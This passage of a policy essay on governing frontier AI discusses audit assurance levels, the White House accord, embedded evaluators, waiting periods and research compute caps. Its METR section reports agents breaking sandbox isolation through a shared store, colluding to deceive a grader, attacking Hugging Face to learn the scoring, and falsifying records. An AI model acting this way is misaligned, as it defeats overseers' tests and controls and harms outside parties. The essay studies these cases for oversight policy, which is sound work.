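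A company rule can also fail because a well-run company can still train a dangerous model, and a small company can sometimes copy a large one's abilities cheaply by training on its models' outputs. Like the state laws, the July FRONTIER Act would miss well-funded start-ups without revenue, because they would not count as large. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against such a start-up if it had trained a model above the computing threshold.

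That threshold will cover fewer dangerous models as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today will take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. The July bill would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it.

Congress could require both a company licence and a separate approval for each major model, as in aviation. The licence could cover security, test environments and the use of AI in research, all of which continue between launches. The model approval could cover each model's particular dangers, including those of a small company's model that did unusually well on weapons or hacking tests. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this, because its tests apply to particular models, while its limits on growth would have to apply to the company, since a single model doesn't have a rate of growth.

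## Outside audits and evaluators inside the companies

A regulator that can block a model still has to find out whether anything is wrong with it, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Staff know which version of a filter they shipped, what the test logs contain and who argued against a launch. An outside auditor sees some of this evidence and reports to people who have no access to it. The federal bills, the Illinois audit duty and a White House agreement of September 2026 all rely on outsiders to do this well.

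### What an auditor can establish

Suppose a developer says that a second AI model reads its agents' reasoning and blocks harmful actions. An auditor can ask three increasingly difficult questions about this monitor:

- Does the practice exist? The auditor checks the logs to see whether the monitor was running, on which systems and on which days.
- Does it work? The auditor plants 100 harmful actions and finds that the monitor blocks 96.
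- Does the evidence support the safety claim? The developer concludes that its agents are very unlikely to cause serious harm. But if they attempt ten harmful actions in a year and the monitor misses 4 percent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.96<sup>10</sup>, or about a third. Real attempts may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

The easiest question for an auditor is whether a safeguard is running, and even that can matter. OpenAI's reasoning monitor was not running on the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The hardest question is whether a system is safe enough, because nobody has agreed on what level of safety is sufficient. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting standards, but an AI auditor who judges a safety claim is mostly giving an expert opinion.

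### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers of an audit know how far to rely on it. Higher levels take longer, require more access and leave less to trust:

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, plus the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
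| 2: moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, full safety cases, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems in areas nobody sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, including model weights, training data and internal messages about safety | Collusion between several parties, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
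| 4: very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, the chips themselves and sites visited at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 1 the highest level anyone had achieved. They thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. Level 4 could support a treaty between rival countries.

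Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can be misleading about the rest. A developer might guard its main chatbot but give one large customer a version with weaker filters. It might run a secure public service but leave the underlying model weights poorly protected. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm when someone connects it to other software. The company may also change a setting the day after the auditor leaves. They therefore suggest that every finding should list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

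### One claim at two levels

Suppose the developer in the earlier example finishes its filter and releases its model. It claims that hired attackers spent 500 hours trying to extract instructions for making a pathogen and failed.

A level 1 auditor has three weeks. The model gives useful instructions when the filter is off, so a lot depends on the filter. The auditor's testers spend 60 hours trying to get past the filter and fail. The auditor also reads a summary of the company's tests and interviews the head of safety. The auditor could fairly conclude that it found no way past the filter and nothing that contradicted the company's account, but it has not verified the company's 500 hours of testing.

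A level 2 auditor spends four months on the same claim. The auditor samples the test logs, repeats some of the attacks and uses statistical signatures to check that the model under audit is the one on sale. The hours add up to 500, but the attackers spent 420 of them on a version with a stricter filter. Engineers loosened the filter ten days before the launch because it was blocking too many biology students, and the attackers had time for only 80 more hours. The claim is therefore false for the model that customers are using.

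Even this auditor could miss a research version with no filter that hundreds of employees use, if the company leaves it off the list of systems. A level 3 auditor would have full computing records, which would probably expose it.

Deeper audits also take longer. If a developer releases a model every two months, a four-month audit of one model will end after its successor is released. A quick level 1 check is therefore better suited to deciding whether to release a particular model, while a level 2 audit is better for things that change slowly, such as how the company keeps test records and who can overrule a failed test.

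### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in

After the break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, each in its own sandbox, an isolated test environment. The exercises' creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a software store that the sandboxes shared. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

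The agents had found a general way to cheat within hours, but their written reasoning shows they believed that a grader would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead they worked together to fool the grader they believed in. Their reasoning also shows that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified the record of what they were doing, though only in small trials.

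Hugging Face could have learned from its own logs that somebody broke in, but not why. The motive matters for any safety condition that relies on tests. If the agents had broken in only to steal answers, OpenAI could have locked the answers away. Agents that cooperate to deceive a grader and experiment with falsifying records also cast doubt on the test results a developer would use to show that it meets the condition.

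The investigators had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 percent of the agents involved in the events under investigation. One of the analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another described a plainly malicious act in misleadingly mild terms. METR saw no specific case of lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Relying on the audited company's model creates a new kind of independence problem for auditors, and using a rival developer's model would reduce it.

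The investigation also left out most of what a regulator would want to know. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigation did not cover those earlier cases, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or its plans to fix the problem. The public learned in detail what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had been careless or whether its fixes would work.

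### Payment, confidentiality and access

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Commercial auditors need fees, and a fee that is trivial to a frontier developer may be a large part of a small auditor's income. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee is not allowed to depend on the findings, as in Illinois.

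The best evidence on this comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

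Brundage and colleagues would likewise require outside funding from level 3 upwards. A levy of $5 million a year on each of six developers would probably raise enough. Assigning auditors at random would help less while so few organisations can do the audits, and rechecking their results is harder because no instrument measures AI safety as directly as a chimney probe measures soot.

Confidentiality gives the company another way to influence an audit. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in public, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. In return, OpenAI let them state at the top of the report whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. Every audit contract could easily provide for a statement like this, which warns readers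 about gaps without revealing secrets, provided that the auditor alone decides what counts as important.

Control of access may be the hardest problem, because it affects even an evaluator who takes no money. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. It also invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps, but they had no right to any of this. To its credit, METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of access would not have had to consider how the wording of its report might affect future invitations.

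METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to the news site The Decoder. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. A company could still refuse this access. In financial auditing, an auditor who cannot get the necessary evidence says so in the formal opinion. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing this rule and having auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds access without a good reason.

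### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Korbak and Balesni were the first two names on the position paper on monitoring models' written reasoning.

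OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

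Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what their instructions allowed. A company needs rules about secrets, since a careless disclosure could help someone steal a model. But if staff don't know what they may share, they are safest telling an evaluator as little as possible. California's whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not reports to a private evaluator such as METR. An audit agreement could add that protection by naming the employees who may speak freely to the evaluator and promising not to punish them for honest answers.

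### The White House accord

Ten days before those dismissals came to light, six companies promised the White House that they would submit to outside audits. They did so in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document dated 29 September 2026 and named after President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

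The accord has four layers of control but set no deadlines for them. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Layer in the accord | Date added in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, including whether they hack into systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
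| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January |

The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They also have to hire an auditor a month before they need minimum standards, so at first the auditor may have little to audit against. Neither the accord nor the new dates specify a level of assurance, so a three-week engagement based largely on the company's own statements could count. The auditor only has to judge whether the company's controls work, not whether they make the model safe enough.

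The accord also carries no legal penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models.

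That is a fair description of the enforcement, but the promises still have some value. All six companies have now said publicly that they need an outside check, which weakens any later argument that audits are impossible or would put their secrets at too much risk. The promises may also be partly enforceable, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests. Still, no signatory has to delay a model because of anything its auditor finds.

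### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had made a stronger promise on access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and named METR as an example of a suitable organisation. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and their training processes. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

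Continuing access solves several problems that METR faced at OpenAI. An evaluator already working inside the company does not need an invitation after an incident, and can see how a model behaves during training instead of reconstructing it from a selection of transcripts. The arrangement could approach level 3 on Brundage and colleagues' scale if the evaluators may look at anything they choose. Level 3 would also require funding from someone other than Anthropic, more than one auditor, and an oversight body that receives unredacted reports.

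The terms of publication matter as much as the access. An evaluator who works like an employee learns many secrets and will normally have to keep them. When METR reviewed the August Risk Report, Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing the company's forecasts. Embedded evaluators could learn much more than METR did and be just as restricted in what they can publish. A workable agreement might let Anthropic remove trade secrets but not the evaluators' conclusions, and let the evaluators disclose an incident after a fixed period even if the company objects.

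Since September, the idea has appeared in proposed legislation, in Amodei's November outline and the SAFE AI Act. The act would use government employees as evaluators. The evaluators' employer affects whether they can compel answers and whom they can tell about their findings.

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, since regulators sometimes station supervisors inside large banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that an evaluator invited in by an AI company lacks, but even those powers do not guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them fast enough.

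### From finding a fault to stopping work

OpenAI may have had a similar problem before the Hugging Face break-in. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about its models and cybersecurity months earlier. If so, someone able to act on those warnings would have helped more than another person giving them. Under most present arrangements, an auditor who finds a fault can do little more than tell management and the board. People who want audits to work as safety conditions have proposed three ways to get companies to act on the findings.

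One option is to publish the findings. A public report lets customers, investors and legislators put pressure on the company, and it works best when the company cannot delay or rewrite it. But publication is slow. METR's account appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, which was fast for such a complex investigation. Publication can also help attackers if the report describes a weakness before the company has repaired it.

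A duty to notify a regulator avoids that danger and can take effect within days. American financial auditors have had one since 1995. If an auditor reports to a company's board that management has failed to deal with a serious illegal act, the company has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the company doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the commission itself, whether or not it resigns. The 72-hour rule for verifiers in the July FRONTIER Act would work in much the same way.

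For now the federal government relies on developers to report their own incidents. In October the White House task force told AI companies to do so and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The order was a response to visa applications submitted by a model that Anthropic was testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Developers' reports are useful, but if California's allegations are right, OpenAI left most of its losses of control out of its public disclosures. An auditor with a separate duty to report would make such omissions riskier.

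The most forceful proposal is an automatic hold, in which a defined event stops the work until someone independent agrees that it can resume. A hold might have helped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. According to METR, agents gained full control of the shared software store on 26 June and were already leaving messages there. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, repaired the weakness that had given the agents control and replaced the store with a fresh copy. It approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were communicating again by the next day, because leaving messages required only the ordinary permission to install software. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

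OpenAI stopped some of the work but decided for itself when to resume. Under an automatic hold, an outside evaluator would have had to confirm that the sandboxes were isolated before work resumed. The evaluator could have put agents in two of them and asked one to pass a message to the other. That test might well have exposed the remaining channel, because it checks for isolation rather than for the particular fault OpenAI had repaired.

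Holds delay work, and frequent holds could delay it severely. If each of the 80 incidents alleged by California had stopped work for five working days, the holds would have totalled 400 working days, though some would have overlapped. Staff also have a reason to understate an incident if they know that reporting it will halt their project. The trigger should therefore be an event that software can record without human judgement, such as a test agent connecting to an outside system, and the hold should cover only the affected model and type of test.

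A private evaluator may also hesitate to stop work worth millions of dollars a day at a company that can end its contract. One solution would be to let the evaluator pause the work for a few days, after which only a regulator could extend the pause. The evaluator would then have to show only that the problem was serious enough for the regulator to examine, and the regulator would have the legal authority to keep the work stopped.

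## Training delays, waiting periods and limits on research compute

A hold after an incident lasts until someone is satisfied that the company has fixed the problem. Other rules would slow AI development by a set amount, whatever the tests show. For example, a company might have to wait 60 days before using each new model in its research, or devote no more than 15 percent of its computing power to making models more capable.

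Supporters of both approaches talk of "pacing the frontier", after an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed in the summer of 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

### Anthropic's four restrictions

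Anthropic adopted small versions of both approaches in November 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists the restrictions that Amodei disclosed in his essay of 30 November:

| Restriction | What Anthropic holds back | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pre-training of its next model, from November until January at the earliest | Enough progress on safety and security |
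| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
| Limited internal deployment | Full in-house use of one frontier model | More testing |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training |

The first three are safety conditions, because someone has to judge when the safeguards or test results are good enough. The waiting period is a speed limit, since it ends after 14 days regardless of how the model performed in tests.

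Amodei wrote that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The extra weeks are mainly for improving the security of the model weights and the next model's alignment. Anthropic did not tie the restart to a specific threshold, such as one of RAND's security levels or a maximum rate of misbehaviour in its alignment tests, so it decides for itself whether it has done enough. Amodei said the company could delay further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

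The company had already moved dozens of technical employees from model-building teams to alignment and security, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

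It is less clear how much the delay sets Anthropic back. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continues, and he expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one generation of models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. The company's embedded evaluators could answer this by comparing the delay with the original training schedule. Investors did not seem worried, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened.

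### The proposed 60 to 90 day wait

The 14-day wait is a trial of a longer one that Amodei wants the law to require. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. During the wait, the company could still test the new model, study its alignment or sell it, unless another rule prevented that.

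Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. It is hard to say where that begins. Anthropic has used AI for years to speed up calculations on its chips and to write code that filters data, and few people would ban that. A waiting period would remove the need to define a starting point. Companies could automate as much research as they liked, but only with models that people had been able to study for two or three months.

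Making a company wait before it uses a new model delays its progress by less than the length of the wait, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the current model lets the company do research at twice the normal pace, and the new one would let it work at three times the normal pace. During a 60-day wait, the company makes 120 normal days of progress instead of 180. It then needs 20 days with the new model to make up the difference. If the new model allowed ten times the normal pace, the company would fall 480 normal days behind and need 48 days to catch up. A waiting period therefore slows a company most when the new model is a large improvement, which is also when there is most reason for caution.

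The law would have to define when a model is "significantly" more capable. A company that improved its model slightly every two weeks could argue that no version was significantly better than the last. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each version with the best model that had already been through the waiting period.

They would also have to define which research counts as improving capabilities. If an engineer uses the new model to fix a bug in the training software, the next model may improve as a result. A strict rule would forbid this, so the company would have to keep the new model away from much of its ordinary programming.

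In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a much longer wait. Their best guess was that companies should not use a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. They argue that this would also postpone when models become able to sabotage AI research or shape their successors to share their own goals.

### Counting and capping research compute

A research compute cap limits the chips available for improving models, whichever model does the work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published a detailed version for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It starts with disclosure:

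1. The company logs every job on its chips, including the type of work, who ran it, which chips it used and for how many hours.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, because newer chips do more work in the same time.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that help make models more capable and those that do not. The company also estimates how much of its computing power is idle.
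4. It publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.
5. It moves computing power from capabilities research to other uses until it is under the cap.

In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of computing power that a company uses for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share it uses to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The shares for misuse classifiers and for other research each rise from 4 to 11 percent. Larsen and Dean model a slightly stricter cap of 15 percent.

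Larsen and Dean define capabilities research broadly, as any computing that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments with algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and using models internally for any of these purposes. Serving customers does not count unless the company trains on the results. Larsen and Dean admit many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as no permitted work makes models much more capable.

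The broad definition would also restrict a lot of alignment research, because that research makes models more useful too. A project that taught a model to follow complicated instructions more faithfully, for instance, would have to compete for space under the cap. The August proposal by Lifland and colleagues avoids some of this difficulty. It would require companies to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check that the research had been published instead of deciding what counts as safety. A company would gain little by disguising capabilities research as safety research if its rivals could then read it.

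A percentage cap also loosens as a company buys more chips. Suppose a company's computing power grows by about 180 percent a year, the rate used in a forecasting model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026). If the company has to cut research from 64 to 15 percent of its computing power, it will be back to its original amount of research computing after about 17 months. A cap set at a fixed quantity avoids this problem. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests 10 percent of what a company spends on computing at the end of 2026, or even zero.

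Larsen and Dean argue that nearly every plan for slowing AI, with or without a cap, would benefit from verified disclosure. Without such disclosure, a company could obey a waiting period on the chips that auditors know about and break it on others.

### How much time each measure would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated how far these measures would push back three milestones. The first is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than the best human experts at virtually every task and could automate nearly all white-collar work. The third is the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which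 AI systems improve AI.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the estimates for Amodei's measures, and Larsen and Dean give the one for the cap:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pre-training | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive | Other research continues |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks for SAR, 4 weeks for TED-AI | It stays in force throughout the period of accelerating progress |
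| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months for SAR, 3.5 to 5 months for TED-AI | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model |
| 15 percent research compute cap | About a year for the intelligence explosion | It starts in January 2027 |

The figures for Amodei's measures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and the figure for the cap is a rough estimate. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pre-training delay, and calls it generous to assume that the longer wait would cover every small improvement.

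A simple approximation helps explain the figures for waiting periods. If models improve continuously, and the pace of research depends only on the model in use, the losses add up to roughly

delay ≈ *w* × ln(*r*),

where *w* is the length of the wait and *r* is how many times faster research is at the milestone than when the rule began. If research becomes 2.7 times as fast, the delay is about one wait. If it becomes 7.4 times as fast, the delay is about two. The project's medians fit this pattern fairly well, with a delay of about one wait before SAR and nearly two before TED-AI.

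In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day period by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposal would not provide that much time.

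The forecasts behind these numbers are less certain than they appear in the table. In November, METR's study of Anthropic implied that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its previous rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November. Lifland and colleagues then moved their forecast for SAR to 2027, but could not establish why the model had been wrong.

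The AI Futures model assumes that AI quickly gets better at every kind of research judgement. Ronbodkin's rival model assumes much slower improvement in judging whether a good test result will prove valuable in practice, because such judgements are hard to check during training. This one assumption moves TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029, and that 20-month difference is longer than any delay in the table. The estimates for waiting periods may be more reliable than the dates, because in the approximation above the delay depends on how much research speeds up, not when.

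The figure of 2 to 3 days for Anthropic's training delay is also a poor measure of the delay's value, because the company is using the time to make its weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. If that work succeeds, it will reduce the risk from the next model even if the model arrives almost on schedule.

### Westover's case against safety cases as the main gate

An alternative to limiting the speed of AI development is to stop work on a model when it looks dangerous and resume once it is safe. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed an early, industry-wide version. Whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its research and development and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. They would all resume only after analysing the danger, taking precautions and reaching agreed safety thresholds.

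In the version that Westover criticises, a company has to present a safety case before it deploys a model. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover objects that this would be the wrong main gate even if a "magic box" could tell auditors exactly which deployments would cause direct harm:

- Someone might steal the company's algorithms or an unfinished model and use them without safeguards.
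- A company that waits until danger is near may be unable to stop in time. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge.
- Rivals and foreign governments may not believe a promise to stop later. A company that slows down now shows that it is serious, and leaves more time to negotiate an agreement.
- Companies would have a reason to avoid public releases and risky tests, so the public would know less about what the best models can do.

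Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while under heavy pressure to let work continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. Companies could then carry on as before, but with official approval. Vague criteria would also make it easier for officials to favour one company over another.

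Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests support much of this second argument. A waiting period or a compute cap does not depend on conclusive test results. An auditor has to check dates and chip records, which is difficult but much closer to ordinary accounting.

The first set of objections applies mainly to a gate that covers only deployment. Amodei's broader proposal would slow AI by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in "safety and security", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A gate on training that includes a security requirement could reduce the risk of theft and stop a company earlier. Someone would still have to decide how much improvement is enough.

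Westover still supports risk assessment but does not want to wait for it to mature. As a stopgap, the government could impose a six-month wait, ban AI research with any model made after January 2026, or limit research compute. Researchers could use the time to develop a science of risk assessment, and governments could try to agree on an international ban that lasts until they know how to build powerful AI safely. Lifland thinks contested decisions about blocking models are unavoidable, but that the government should still have the power to block them because the alternative is to trust the companies' own judgement.

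### What a speed limit ignores

A speed limit on AI development treats careful and careless companies alike. Under a 60-day waiting period, a company whose model's reasoning is easy to monitor must wait as long to use it for research as a company whose opaque model has already broken out of a test environment. The careless company does not have to spend those 60 days on safety.

A cap on research compute can give companies a reason to use more dangerous training methods. Suppose a new method produces much safer models than the existing one but needs ten times as much computing power. Without a cap, a company might be able to use the new method. If it could use only 15 percent of its chips for capabilities research, it would have a strong reason to choose the existing, more dangerous method.

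Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August that measures like these are "imperfect proxies" for reducing risk. Ideally, they wrote, the law would limit risk itself, and independent assessors would enforce the limit. Companies would then have a reason to agree on algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, and could move quickly when they had good evidence of safety. As one example, they suggested a limit of 1 percent per month on the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. That compounds to about 11 percent over a year (1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>), which few people would accept from any other industry. Assessors would also have to tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent risk, and no current method can do that reliably. Lifland and colleagues accept that such a system would take more preparation and be easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

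The two kinds of rule also restrict different steps. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose filter will not be ready until June, finishes training on 1 March 2028. Under a condition on release, the company could still start using the model to build a successor at once. A 60-day waiting period would prevent that research use until 30 April, but the company could sell the model in March with the weak filter. A law with both rules would prevent both the research use and the sale until 30 April. After that, the company could use the model to improve its successor even if tests had shown that it sabotages research, unless the law also made internal deployment conditional on a safety check.

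This is a good argument for combining a minimum wait with a gate. The wait would guarantee evaluators time to look for problems, and a clearly bad result would extend it. If the evidence were ambiguous, the minimum would still apply, so the company could not use the uncertainty to justify starting early.

### The cost of going slower

One objection to every measure that slows AI is that it could delay medical advances. Amodei, who supports pacing, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay could leave many people without a cure that would have saved them. A compute cap would reduce this harm somewhat, since more chips would serve customers, including doctors and scientists using existing models. But the cap would not help people whose treatment depends on a better model.

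Delays could also reduce the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A two-month delay would fit within that lead, but the year of delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their cap might use up all of it. Westover replies, as do Lifland and colleagues, that Chinese developers depend partly on copying American models, so slower American progress would slow them too. That is plausible, but neither source estimates by how much. Larsen and Dean would use the year to put a more durable system in place.

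Other critics think Amodei's measures are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control of its AI. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop work on superintelligence whatever its competitors do. Amodei rejects stopping partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

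The word "pacing" now covers everything from a two-week experiment to a ban on using any computing power for capabilities research. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that this broad usage confuses the political debate. Opponents can attack supporters for policies those supporters do not want, and supporters can promise benefits that their preferred measure would not deliver. Leicht distinguishes pacing from a pause, which he considers a mistake if it means stopping and later resuming from a worse position. Under pacing, the stronger security and society's defences were, the faster development could go.

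On that definition, a fixed wait or a constant cap is only a starting point, because someone has to keep adjusting it. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait, and Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities and change the compute limits in response. Both proposals would bring back some of the judgement that makes safety cases difficult. But an official who misjudged the evidence would set the wrong speed while the existing limit still applied, whereas a mistaken approval at a safety gate could let a dangerous model through with no restriction.

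Leicht expects the government to attempt some form of pacing soon, and warns that if nobody works out the details beforehand, policymakers will hurriedly adopt a flawed version. Companies could start logging and disclosing how they use their chips before anyone agrees on how fast AI development should go. Larsen and Dean argue that a system the companies had already built and tested would make a later law quicker to write and easier to apply.

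## Enforcement through computer chips and international agreements

A company that logs its own chip use can leave computing jobs out of the log, so some researchers want to build safety conditions into the chips themselves. Others want a treaty, because an American limit on AI research does not bind developers in China. The two plans overlap. Governments that distrust each other would need some way to check what is running in each other's data centres, and the chips could provide it.

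### A secure processor beside the chip

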